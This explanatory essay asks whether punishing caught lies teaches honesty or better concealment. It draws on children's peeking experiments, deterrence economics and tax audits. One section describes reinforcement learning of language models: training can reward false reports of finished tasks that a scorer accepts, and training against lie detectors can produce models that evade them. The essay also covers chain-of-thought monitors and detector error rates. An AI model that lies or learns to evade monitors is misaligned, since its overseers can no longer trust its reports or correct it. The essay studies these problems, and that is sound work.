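# Whether punishing caught lies produces honesty or better liars

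## What a punished liar can learn

People often punish lies to encourage honesty, and engineers now do something similar with artificial intelligence systems. Researchers in psychology, economics, organisational studies and machine learning disagree about how well this works. People can only punish the lies they detect, so punishment gives liars a reason both to be honest and to get better at lying.

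In a simple example, an adult puts a toy on a table behind a four-year-old, tells the child not to look at it and leaves the room. The child turns round and looks while the adult watches through a window. The adult comes back and asks, "Did you peek?" The child says no, and the adult sends the child to sit in the corner.

The child has done two things wrong. Peeking is the misdeed, and denying it is the lie. A child who peeks may also truthfully say so, which is an admission. The time in the corner might be a penalty for the peeking, for the denial or for both. It can also become a penalty on admission, which few adults intend, because from the child's side the penalty arrives at the moment of admission. Suppose that peeking brings a penalty F whenever the adult learns of it, and that lying about it adds a further penalty L. A child who admits to peeking receives F for certain, while a child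 who denies it receives F + L if the adult sees through the lie and no penalty otherwise.

After the corner, the child may stop peeking. The child may go on peeking but start to admit it. Or the child may go on peeking and lying and get better at concealment, which covers anything that makes a misdeed or a lie harder to detect: listening for footsteps, keeping a straight face, preparing a story. A parent who counts caught lies cannot tell these outcomes apart, because that count is a product of four numbers:

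caught lies = children × share who peek × share of peekers who lie × share of lies caught

The last factor is the detection rate. A fall in any of the last three factors lowers the count by the same proportion. The invented figures below start from 100 children and 30 caught lies and halve one factor at a time.

| | Peek | Lie | Detection rate | Caught lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 80 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
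| Children stop peeking | 40 | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Children start admitting | 80 | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Children hide it better | 80 | 60 | 25% | 15 |

In the last row, the children behave as badly as before, but 45 of their lies succeed, up from 30. The parent sees the same improvement in all three cases. Telling them apart requires a record of the misdeeds that does not depend on catching the liar.

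### Choice, learning and selection

Penalties can change behaviour in three ways, which require very different things of the liar. One is deliberate choice, in which the liar knows the rule, guesses the chance of discovery and weighs the penalty against the gain. This requires foresight but not experience, so a threat can work on somebody who has never suffered the penalty.

An individual can also learn from outcomes. Behaviour that led to a bad outcome becomes rarer and behaviour that led to a good one becomes more common, whether or not the learner could explain why. This may describe very young children better than deliberate choice does. Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022), in *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, tested 252 Polish toddlers and classed 27% of those who had peeked at a forbidden toy as liars. But 40% of the toddlers who had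 not peeked said that they had. These children were probably just agreeing with an adult, and the researchers concluded that the first denials are likewise more spontaneous than deliberate.

Punishment can make a group of liars harder to catch through selection, even if no individual changes. Suppose 100 employees at a firm falsify their expenses. Half are clumsy, and an audit catches 80% of them; half are skilled, and it catches 10%. The firm dismisses the 45 who are caught. Of the 55 who remain, 45 are skilled, so the next audit catches only about 23% of the cheats, down from 45%. The penalty has removed many liars, which is a real gain, but those who remain are harder to catch as a group. The psychologist Michael Lewis, in American Scientist's *The Origins of Lying and Deception in Everyday Life* (2015), raises the possibility that evolution has acted on deception in a similar way, and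 cites Richard Byrne's finding that primates with a larger neocortex deceive more. That correlation fits the idea but cannot show that punishment caused the selection.

### The temptation-resistance task

Developmental psychologists have a standard procedure that provides the missing record of the misdeed. *Children's Conceptual Knowledge of Lying and Its Relation to Their Actual Behaviors* (Talwar, Lee and colleagues, 2002) used the following version with children aged three to seven.

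1. The child sits facing away from a table and guesses toys from the sounds they make. The first two are easy.
2. An assistant calls the experimenter away to the telephone. The experimenter promises a prize for a correct guess at the next toy, puts it on the table, tells the child not to peek and leaves. The toy is a Barney doll, and the sound is music from a greeting card that has nothing to do with Barney, so listening does not help.
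3. The child is alone for a minute while a hidden camera records. A turn of the head of more than 90 degrees, with the eyes open and on the toy, counts as peeking.
4. The experimenter, who does not know what the child did, rattles the doorknob as a warning, comes in, covers the toy with a cloth and asks whether the child peeked.

Many versions add a follow-up question. In *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the experimenter next asked what the toy was. A child who denies peeking and then names the toy reveals the lie.

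The task therefore measures separately who peeked, which peekers lied about it and, with the follow-up, how well they kept up the lie. Nobody tells the children to deceive, so the lies are their own. The task also measures conduct rather than opinion, and the two can differ. In the first experiment by Talwar and colleagues, 75% of the children said they would own up if they broke a glass at home, but 74% of those who had peeked lied about it.

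The basic task does not include punishment. In that study, nobody confronted the children afterwards, and all of them received a prize. The task provides a baseline. Researchers can add a threat or a promise to it, or compare results between settings, as in a study of two West African schools with very different discipline.

The baseline depends heavily on age. These are the figures from the same experiment:

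| Age | Children who peeked | Share of peekers who lied |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 19 | 84% |
| 5 | 20 | 80% |
| 6 | 19 | 95% |
| 7 | 19 | 84% |

With about 20 children in each row, one child changes a percentage by four or five points, so the changes after age four mean little. The jump between three and the later ages is more reliable, though other studies place it at somewhat different ages. In the research that Białecka-Pikul and colleagues reviewed, 20% to 30% of peekers lied at two, 50% to 60% at four and more than 80% after five. *The Development of Lie-telling* (Williams, 2015) reports a rate of 29% between two and a half and three and a half. Lewis's group designed a "do not peek" version of the task for children who barely speak. They found that 38% of the youngest peekers denied peeking, 38% admitted it and the rest gave no answer. At six, every child who had peeked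 denied it.

The rise does not continue indefinitely. In *Truthful but Misleading*, a study whose participants included children as young as six, 42 of the 51 who cheated lied about it, but the older cheaters were less likely to lie. The rates also depend on the set-up. UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie* describes an experiment with school-age children. When the experimenter had not lied to them, about 60% peeked and about 60% of the peekers lied. When the experimenter had first told them a lie, nearly 80% peeked and nearly 90% of the peekers lied.

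Children also get better at concealing lies as they get older, even when no experimenter punishes them. In one study summarised by The Conversation, 74% of the children who lied gave themselves away when asked a follow-up question. The share was around 80% at ages three and four, 70% at five and 50% at six and seven. To show that punishment produces better liars, a study therefore has to compare children of the same age. Otherwise, improvement that comes with age will look like an effect of punishment.

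### Training a language model by reward

The same three outcomes are possible for a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece. It chooses each piece according to probabilities that it computes from the text so far, using billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first fit these numbers to a large body of writing. Many then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher score more frequent.

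In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same request, and a scorer gives each one a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that responses that scored above the group's average become more probable and the others less so. After many repetitions, the model has acquired a policy, a rule that maps situations to responses. The scorer can be a person or a program that tests whether code runs. Often it is a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer.

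Punishing a model here means giving its response a lower score. The model need not feel the penalty or even represent it. The training procedure also has no information about why a response scored well, so if a model falsely reports that it finished a task and the scorer accepts the report, training strengthens the false report just as it would a true one. This is learning by one individual, but it also resembles selection, because the model produces varied attempts and training strengthens those that succeed. Deliberate choice may also play a part when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers (its chain of thought), because that reasoning can take the scorer into account.

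Two features of the procedure affect how far a model can wander towards concealment. Some methods let the model learn from its own attempts, while others use fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses that somebody prepared in advance. A model that makes its own attempts can stumble on a lie that the scorer misses, and can then receive a reward for it. Developers also commonly subtract a charge for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. What the training maximises is then

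reward − β × divergence

where the divergence (technically the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the model's responses have moved from the earlier version's, and β sets how much that movement costs.

### Monitors, lie detectors and their errors

A scorer can penalise only detected lies, so developers add monitors, which are people or programs that watch behaviour or reasoning and flag wrongdoing. Some monitors read the chain of thought. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave a second language model the full transcript, including the reasoning, and asked it to grade from 0 to 10 its confidence that the first model had lied. They counted a grade of 8 or more as a lie.

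In the narrower, machine-learning sense, a lie detector is a classifier that estimates whether a model's answer is deceptive from its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Building one requires examples of known lies. To produce them, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) has a model judge whether statements are true, under an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise judges correctly, which excludes honest mistakes. Training then searches for a weighted combination of activations that separates the lies from the honest replies.

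The detector gives each answer a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which it flags the answer as a lie. The true positive rate, also called the detection rate, is the share of lies it flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) could raise their detector's true positive rate from about 35% to 99.8% only by letting the false positive rate rise from zero to 25%.

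Human judges perform poorly on these rates. Gongola, Scurich and Quas combined 45 experiments in which adults judged children's statements. According to Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, the adults recognised 47.5% of the lies and 63.8% of the truths, so their false positive rate was about 36%. If such adults hear 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies, they will catch about 48 of the lies and mistake about 326 of the truths for lies. A child punished on the basis of these judgments learns little about honesty, because most of the penalties follow true statements.

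Detectors for language models can do much better than this, but their published rates should be read with caution. An earlier detector had a reported true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set its threshold, and the corrected figure was 73.2%. They also tested several detectors on models they had trained to hold a secret and deny it. On lies produced by prompting, the three detectors that did not read the chain of thought typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85 in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. On the trained liars they scored between 0.50 and 0.65, and guessing would score 0.50. The monitor that read the chain of thought still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

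None of those models had been trained against the detectors. Once a detector's verdict feeds into the reward, its detection rate can change as the model learns, as in the last row of the table of peeking children. Fewer alarms could then mean either that the model lies less or that it evades the detector more often. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector produced honest models under some conditions and evasive ones under others. To tell which they had, they needed a way to identify lies without relying on the detector, as the hidden camera did for the children. They gave each model background facts that established the true answer, and had a separate language model check the responses for deception. The checker's verdicts agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

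## The case that punishment makes honesty pay

The most hopeful view of punishment comes from economics. On this view people lie when lying is the cheaper course, so a penalty that makes it the dearer one will produce the truth without any change in the liar's character. Economists call this deterrence, and its standard model is the work of the American economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, argued that a person commits an offence when its expected utility is higher than the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility is a measure of how much the person values an outcome, and for an offence it comes to

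p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is what the offence brings in, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction and U converts money into utility. A rise in p or in f lowers the total and should therefore reduce the number of offences.

According to Becker, offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but differ in what they stand to gain or lose. The model requires only that people do less of something when they expect to lose more by doing it. They don't need perfect knowledge or rapid calculation.

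### When the truth is cheaper

The same reasoning extends to a wrongdoer who has to choose between admitting a misdeed and denying it. An admission costs the misdeed penalty F. If somebody detects lies with probability p, a lie costs p(F + L) on average, where L is the added lie penalty, and the truth is cheaper when

p(F + L) > F, or p > F / (F + L)

The right-hand side is a threshold that the detection rate has to exceed.

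| Misdeed penalty (F) | Lie penalty (L) | Detection rate above which truth is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 (never reached) |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 |

In the top row lying is cheaper at any detection rate below 1, because the worst that can happen to a liar is what happens to everybody who admits. A parent who punishes peeking but lets the denial pass gives the child a reason to deny. The bottom row is less obvious. Doubling both penalties leaves the threshold where it was, so a parent who becomes stricter about everything does nothing to favour the truth. What counts is the size of L relative to F. (Reducing F for those who admit would also lower the threshold, but that is a separate proposal.)

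Rearranging shows that, at a detection rate of p, the lie penalty L must exceed F(1 − p)/p. Adults catch 47.5% of children's lies, so L has to be slightly larger than F. If they caught 5%, L would have to be more than 19 times as large as F.

Punishing lies can also deter the misdeed itself. Suppose that peeking is worth 8 to a child, F and L are both 10, and the adult catches 30% of lies. The child would lose 10 by admitting but only 6 on average by denying, so the child gains by peeking and lying. If the adult raises L to 30, the average loss from denying rises to 12. Admitting now brings the smaller penalty, but that penalty is still 10, so peeking is no longer worthwhile. A child who values peeking at more than 10 will still peek, but will then do better to admit it. This is the strongest form of the deterrence view, because the same penalty reduces misdeeds and leads children to admit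 more of those that remain.

### What the condition assumes

The calculation assumes that the wrongdoer knows the odds. It also assumes that effort spent on hiding cannot lower the detection rate, and the opposing view, that punishment teaches concealment, starts by rejecting that assumption. Finally, it leaves out any moral reluctance to lie, which many people plainly have. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. Participants saw a random outcome in private, such as the roll of a die, and could earn more by misreporting it. On average they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues attribute this mainly to a preference for being honest and for being seen as honest.

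A deterrence theorist can accommodate this finding fairly easily. If lying causes the liar discomfort m, caught or not, the detection rate above which honesty is the better choice falls to (F − m)/(F + L). With F and L at 10 and m at 4, it falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Conscience and punishment then both encourage honesty, provided that punishment does not weaken conscience.

Mistaken accusations are harder to absorb. Suppose that an adult disbelieves a share q of truthful denials and punishes them as lies. An innocent child who tells the truth then expects to lose q(F + L), and if that is more than F, a false confession is the better choice. For the truth to be cheaper for guilty and innocent alike, the threshold has to lie between the two rates:

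q < F / (F + L) < p

For adults judging children's statements, q was about 36% and p was 47.5%. With F at 10, only lie penalties between about 11 and 18 satisfy both conditions. The penalty of 30 that worked well earlier would now drive innocent children to confess. Even a penalty of 15 leaves children little reason not to peek, because a child who did not peek expects to lose about 9 and a child who peeked and admits it loses 10. A heavy lie penalty therefore needs an accurate detector, a requirement missing from the simple condition.

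### Fines for false reports

Laboratory experiments can vary the size of a fine and its probability separately. In *Essays in Behavorial and Experimental Economics*, Laske reports a set of such experiments run with Saccardo and Gneezy. An online participant, the sender, learned the result of a ten-sided die and sent a message about it to a second participant, the receiver, who then had to name a number. If that number matched the die, the sender earned $5 and the receiver $15; otherwise the amounts were reversed. Only the sender knew this, and so had a reason to send a false number. Senders were also due a $10 participation fee, but the experimenters paid out these sums to only one participant in 20, chosen at random.

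With no audits, 51.7% of senders lied. Other senders read that the experimenters would check some messages and that a lie would cost them half of their earnings (the low fine) or all of them (the high fine). Each sender made one decision and saw one combination of fine and audit probability. There were about 150 senders in each group, and these are the shares who lied:

| Chance of an audit | Low fine | High fine |
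|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.5% | 24.7% |
| 10% | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| 25% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 34.2% | 23.0% |

Any audit reduced lying, and the high fine reduced it further, from 33.2% to 22.5% across the four audit probabilities. But a tenfold rise in the chance of an audit made no difference. This fits poorly with Becker's model, in which the chance of an audit and the size of the fine should work together to deter lying. If the receiver believes the message, a truthful sender ends up with $15 and an undetected liar with $25. Telling the truth therefore has the higher expected payoff only when the chance of an audit exceeds 80% with the low fine, or 40% with the high one. Only one of the eight groups met that condition. In the group with a 5% chance of the low fine, lying fell by more than a third even though a lie was worth $24.38 on average. The senders seem to have responded to whether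 there was a penalty and how large it was, rather than to its expected cost.

Two variations brought the probability back in. When senders saw all four probabilities side by side and chose a message for each, their lying under the high fine fell from 19.8% at a 5% chance of an audit to 3.1% at a 50% chance. In the other variation, 929 people played 20 rounds and learned after each one whether they had faced an audit. In round one the probability again had no effect. From the second round on it did:

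- With the low fine, people lied in 29.7% of rounds at a 5% chance of an audit and in 19.4% at a 50% chance.
- With the high fine, the rate fell from 16.3% to under 12%.

People did not lie more after learning that audits were rare, although the experimenters had expected them to. Laske's interpretation is that people struggle to judge whether a single probability is large or small until they can compare it with another or have experienced it for a while.

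Penalties clearly reduced lying in these experiments, but concealment was impossible. An audit compared the message with the die and could not fail, so a sender had no way to become harder to catch. The results therefore cannot show whether penalties also produce better liars.

### Tax returns in Denmark

Tax evaders can hide their lies, and they risk their own money. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) report a field experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and left the other half unaudited. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people in both halves.

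The audits found that the evasion rate was close to zero for income that a third party reports to the tax authority, such as a salary reported by an employer, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reports. The truth condition predicts this difference. A false salary figure contradicts a document that the authority already holds, so the detection rate is close to 1 and almost any penalty is enough. The authority has no such document for cash takings, so a false figure goes undetected unless an auditor investigates.

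This comparison is not conclusive by itself, because people were not randomly assigned to be employees or run a business, and the two groups may differ in other ways. The audits and letters were randomly assigned, which avoids that problem. Both had significant effects on self-reported income the following year, and neither affected income reported by third parties, where there was little evasion left to deter. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that announcing a high probability of future audits brought in substantial revenue.

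If people only got better at hiding income, fewer lies would be caught, but declared income would not rise. The extra declarations are therefore a real gain in truthfulness, though possibly a partial one, since a taxpayer may declare only the income an auditor is likely to find.

Kleven and colleagues also examined the gain from lying, using points where the Danish tax rate jumps and an honest declaration therefore costs more. Evasion of self-reported income was higher where the rate was higher, but the effect was small. For these taxpayers, the opportunity to evade mattered much more than the reward.

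### Certainty and severity

Judges and criminologists have long held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, an idea that goes back at least to the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria in 1764. For lies, the truth condition explains part of this. Suppose F and L are both 10 and the detection rate is 0.4, so that the expected penalty is 8 for a lie and 10 for an admission. Doubling the detection rate raises the expected penalty for a lie to 16. Doubling L raises it only to 12, because L is only part of a detected liar's penalty. Doubling both F and L raises it to 16 but also raises the penalty for an admission to 20, so lying still carries the lower expected penalty.

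In Becker's model of offences in general, however, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect on the average loss as doubling the punishment. Offenders will respond more to the probability only if they like risk, and Becker took the available crime statistics to show that they do. If they were neutral about risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few very severely, since police and courts cost money and a fine only transfers it. Similarly, if a misdeed carried a penalty of 10 and lying about it added 990, lying would have a higher expected penalty than telling the truth at any detection rate above 1%.

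The trouble with such a scheme is that people who lie repeatedly learn from experience, and when detection is rare, their lies usually go unpunished. A 5% chance of losing 200 and a 50% chance of losing 20 both mean an average loss of 10 per lie. But about 60% of liars facing the first penalty will get through their first ten lies unpunished, compared with about one in a thousand facing the second. Psychologists have found that people tend to give a rare event too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn about it from experience. Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* reports that frequent mild punishments worked better than rare severe ones in an experimental study led by Kinneret Teodorescu, which is consistent with that finding.

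*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) found that heavier sanctions reduced taking but did little to make detection seem likelier. The experiment put 675 people into groups of three. One member of each group could take about €9 that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. That person knew the sanction for getting caught but not the probability, which another member had chosen from a range of 25% to 85%. Where people had set the sanction deliberately, heavier sanctions went with higher detection probabilities. But only about a third of the potential takers expected detection to rise with the sanction. Another third expected it to fall, and the average estimate did not change with the sanction.

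Drivers can overlook the severity of a fine. In Finland, speeding fines jump at 20 km/h over the limit, where they start to depend on the driver's income. By Becker's reasoning, many drivers should keep just below that speed. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found no cluster of drivers there. Perhaps drivers do not know the rule, or cannot control their speed that finely. Drivers who received a larger fine reoffended less, but only for a short time.

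Harsher penalties can still deter. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, which draws on traffic data from the United States and Israel, shows that drivers run far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of getting caught goes up. Drivers with convictions for violence or theft ran more red lights than others but responded just as strongly to the fine, which supports Becker on motives. The earlier laboratory experiments that Laske reviews disagree about which deters more. One with 139 participants found fines the stronger deterrent, one with 46 found that only the probability mattered, and one with 408 found the two equally effective. Laske's own one-shot results favour fines, and the chapter recommends harsher fines over more frequent checks for small-scale dishonesty. The most plausible explanation for these differences is that people can grasp a fine on first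 reading but have to experience a detection rate. If so, certainty should matter most for people who repeatedly face the same temptation and soon learn whether their last lie was caught, as a child at home does.

### Compliance and honesty

Critics of the deterrence view object that compliance under audit is not honesty, since a Danish employee who declares a salary the tax authority already knows about has only passed up a lie that was bound to fail. Kleven and colleagues largely agree. According to NBER's summary, they conclude that low evasion in advanced economies has more to do with third-party reporting than with moral reluctance to cheat.

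A deterrence theorist can accept all of this and ask why it matters. The tax authority needs correct returns and a parent who asks about the toy needs a true answer, but neither has to know the motive behind it. On Becker's account, an honest person is someone who would lose more than they gain by lying, whether through guilt, a damaged reputation or a fine, so there is no separate honest character for punishment to produce. Most people in the die-roll studies needed no fine, but penalties are meant for the others, and for occasions when the temptation is larger than a few dollars.

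This reply works only if the checking continues. The change in what audited Danish taxpayers reported a year later may be a lasting effect, or they may simply have expected another audit. The Finnish drivers soon went back to speeding. So the theorist can claim that punishment keeps people honest under permanent supervision, but not that it reforms liars. Supervision is easy for salaries, since employers report them every year whatever the employee says. It is much harder for income that only the taxpayer knows about, and there the threat of an audit also gives the taxpayer a reason to arrange the books so that an auditor will find nothing.

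## The case that punishment teaches concealment

Liars can lower their chance of being caught, and the more they stand to lose, the more reason they have to try. The deterrence view instead treats the detection rate as something that the parent or the tax authority sets. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, states as a general principle of law enforcement that punishing an act discourages it, but also encourages those who still commit it to work harder at not getting caught. Lowering the chance of discovery by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to an offender facing a $100,000 fine, and $2,000 if the fine is $200,000.

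Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added offenders' efforts to avoid getting caught to the economic model of punishment. Becker had reasoned that very high fines and little policing could be the cheapest policy. Malik showed that when offenders can pay to lower their chance of getting caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one, because it can lead them to spend too much on hiding.

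### What a better lie is worth

Suppose that a wrongdoer can pay a cost c to lower the detection rate from p to some smaller rate s. The cost may be money, practice or the effort of preparing a story. A skilled lie then costs, on average,

c + s(F + L)

and it is cheaper than admitting the misdeed when this total is below F. In the table below, p is 0.6 and skill halves it to 0.3.

| Misdeed penalty (F) | Lie penalty (L) | Cost of admitting | Cost of an unskilled lie | Cost of a skilled lie | Value of halving the detection rate |
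|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 6 + c | 6 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 24 | 12 + c | 12 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 24 | 12 + c | 12 |

In the top row, an unskilled liar can expect less punishment for telling the truth than for lying, so on the deterrence view the penalties are high enough. A skilled liar does better to lie whenever c is below 4. Raising L to 30 makes the truth the better choice again. Raising F to 30 instead makes lying the better choice even without skill, and it doubles the benefit of halving the detection rate. A parent who responds to a lie about peeking by punishing peeking more severely has moved from the top row to the bottom one.

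The middle row is the best case for deterrence, and it holds up fairly well. For anyone who is free to admit the truth, a higher L always makes a skilled lie less attractive. But some people will lie anyway, perhaps because admitting the truth would also end their job or marriage, and for them skill is now worth 12 instead of 6. The row also assumes that skill can only halve the detection rate. A liar who can get it down to 0.1 faces an average penalty of 4, and will still lie if c is below 6.

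Someone who learns to lie well can also reuse the skill. At the penalties in the top row, a person who has to give up 20 to learn it would lose 26 in all by lying once, compared with 10 by admitting the misdeed. Over ten misdeeds, however, the skilled liar loses 20 + 60 = 80, while a person who admits each one loses 100. Baha (2022), in *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive criminals*, likewise separates the short-term incentive to commit fraud from the long-term incentive to invest in better methods.

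Good lies take effort. According to Sanchirico, a successful liar has to do most of an investigator's work beforehand, such as visiting the witnesses, looking for contradictions in the story and checking it against train timetables and sight lines. Companies pay staff or outside auditors to make sure employees destroy documents on schedule, and the chip maker Rambus allegedly held an annual "shred day". Some forms of concealment, such as never writing anything down, leave nothing to punish. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* argues that deterring the punishable forms does not necessarily reduce concealment overall.

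### Lying about the lie

A lie about a misdeed is a form of concealment, so the lie penalty L is a penalty on concealment, and the same principle applies to it. L discourages lying, but it also gives those who still lie a reason to hide the lie. Sanchirico's example is the rapper Lil' Kim, who lied to a grand jury about a shooting and then, at her perjury trial, lied about having lied.

A further penalty for covering up a lie gives the liar a reason to hide the cover-up too. At each step, the liar weighs the penalty for the new act of concealment against the penalty it helps to avoid. Sanchirico concludes that penalties would have to rise with each step to discourage the whole chain, and that no court could distinguish the steps reliably enough to impose them.

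A single high penalty for every kind of concealment does not solve the problem either. Suppose the fine is $400,000 both for lying and for hiding the lie. One more hour of work on the cover-up lowers the chance of a fine for the lie by three percentage points and raises the chance of a fine for the cover-up by one. That hour reduces the liar's expected fines by 2% of $400,000, or $8,000. If the authorities raise both fines to $1 million, the same hour reduces them by $20,000, and a calculating liar will put in more hours.

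A higher fine also has the opposite effect, because it reduces the number of lies and so leaves fewer to cover up. Sanchirico accepts that either effect may be larger, and does not propose abolishing penalties for perjury.

### Learning from inspections

All of this assumes that liars calculate, but the most direct evidence that enforcement can teach concealment comes from people who learned by experience. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* describes a field experiment in which inspectors monitored and penalised vendors who were illegally selling Pacific hake, a critically endangered fish. Because the vendors could keep selling it secretly, the researchers sent mystery shoppers, posing as ordinary customers, to check whether it was still available, just as the peeking task uses a hidden camera to check for peeking.

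Visits at random times reduced the true availability of hake much more than visits on a predictable schedule. The researchers also tried more frequent visits to stop vendors from moving their sales to another time, but these backfired because the vendors learned faster and cheated more effectively. Experience of frequent audits reduced lying in Laske's experiments, where nobody could hide a lie, but the hake vendors could hide their cheating and learned how the inspectors worked from each visit. The experiment varied the pattern of inspections, so it cannot show whether a heavier fine would have taught the vendors even more.

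*Deterring fraud by looking away* (Okat, 2016) argues on theoretical grounds that auditors deter fraud better by changing methods at random, because people who face the same method many times can learn its weaknesses.

### Who is left after the liars go

Concealment can also become more common in a group even if nobody learns anything. The earlier example of falsified expenses contained only cheats, but this one has 100 agents, of whom 50 are honest, 30 are clumsy liars and 20 are skilled liars. A check catches 80% of the clumsy liars and 10% of the skilled ones, and whoever runs the group removes the 26 who are caught.

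| | Honest | Clumsy liars | Skilled liars | Honest share of the group | Skilled share of liars | Detection rate at the next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 40% | 52% |
| After | 50 | 6 | 18 | 68% | 75% | 28% |

Punishment has made the firm more honest overall but left a more skilled group of liars. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm a skilled liar can do. If every undetected lie does the same small harm, the removal was a clear success, because there are now fewer liars, both skilled and unskilled. If one well-hidden fraud can ruin the firm, the removal achieved little, because 18 of the 20 people capable of it are still there.

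The result is less favourable when the group must replace the people it removes. If the 26 newcomers come from the same mix as the original 100, the group will have about 23 skilled liars after the first round, more than it started with. The honest share still rises, to 63%. If checks and replacements continue every round, the number of skilled liars doesn't fall below 20 until the sixth round, because each clumsy liar removed opens a place that a skilled one may fill.

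### Goodhart's law

In all of these cases, the number of caught lies becomes a worse guide to the number of lies told. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. A common short version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

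The number of caught lies is a reasonable measure of lying only if the detection rate stays constant, and punishment gives liars a reason to lower that rate. *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (2008), which extends Malik's model, found that harsher policies can lead to fewer arrests even as offenders commit more crimes.

The law applies to a measure that carries a penalty only if somebody gains from a change in the measure and the measure is easier to change than the thing it stands for. The second condition was missing in Laske's experiments and is largely missing for Danish salaries. Selection is an exception to the first condition, because it can spoil a measure without anybody trying to.

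### Revenue and costs in Ecuador

Third-party reports worked well in Denmark, but companies pay tax on profit, so a company that has to declare more revenue can cancel the effect by declaring more costs. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority began to confront firms about their revenue. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 emails to firms that had declared less revenue than the total reported by their customers, banks and other sources. The emails asked firms to correct their returns from earlier years. The business of those years was over, so firms could change only what they reported.

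Between 11% and 19% of firms filed a corrected return, depending on the round. Firms in the first round learned only that there was a discrepancy, and those that raised their declared revenue did so by an average of 36 cents for every missing dollar. In later rounds, the email also included the authority's figure for revenue. Firms then made up 93 cents of every missing dollar, and more than a third of those that filed a correction matched the authority's figure exactly, compared with 6% in the first round. They seem to have declared what they thought the authority already knew.

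The firms also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, so taxable profit rose by less than four cents for each dollar that the authority had found missing. The average firm that filed a correction added $86,036 in revenue and $80,184 in costs, and its tax went up by $1,851. The exercise brought in about $2 million, compared with about $23 million if the same firms had matched the authority's revenue figures and changed nothing else.

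Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably false. Honest correction cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because 28% of the firms that received an email had originally declared no revenue at all, and the cost that firms raised most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. Some of the added costs may still have been real. Ecuador's tax authority looked for suspiciously low profit rates, so a firm that hid revenue had a reason to leave out genuine costs as well and appear smaller than it was.

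The study is better evidence about partial detection than about punishment. The authority exposed one false figure without penalising it, and under Ecuadorian law it could not prosecute a firm for ignoring an email. The firms had little to fear, which explains why few responded. Those that did respond moved the lie to a line the authority could not check.

### Fewer lies or costlier ones

Even if punishment leads some liars to switch methods, a deterrence theorist can still expect others to stop. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied a Philippine crackdown on one method of avoiding import duty. The crackdown applied only to shipments from certain countries, so Yang compared them with shipments from other countries. Importers used the targeted method less but shifted substantially to another, and Yang could not rule out that total avoidance stayed the same. However, the shift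 was greater for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, as one would expect if switching methods has a fixed cost that only large evaders find worth paying. Small evaders may have stopped avoiding duty instead of switching.

Punishing lies increases the burden even on those who keep lying. In the earlier example, the child values peeking at 8, F is 10 and the detection rate is 0.6. Without a lie penalty, peeking and denying it brings an average loss of 6, so the child peeks. With L at 10, the child could give up 3 to halve the detection rate, but the average loss would then be 3 + 6 = 9, more than peeking is worth. The possibility of concealment weakens the penalty without cancelling it. Sanchirico agrees that the time and money an offender spends on hiding add to the burden of committing the offence. Tabbach, in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, goes further,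 arguing that the law should sometimes encourage offenders to spend on avoiding punishment, because that spending can replace imprisonment, which is more expensive for society.

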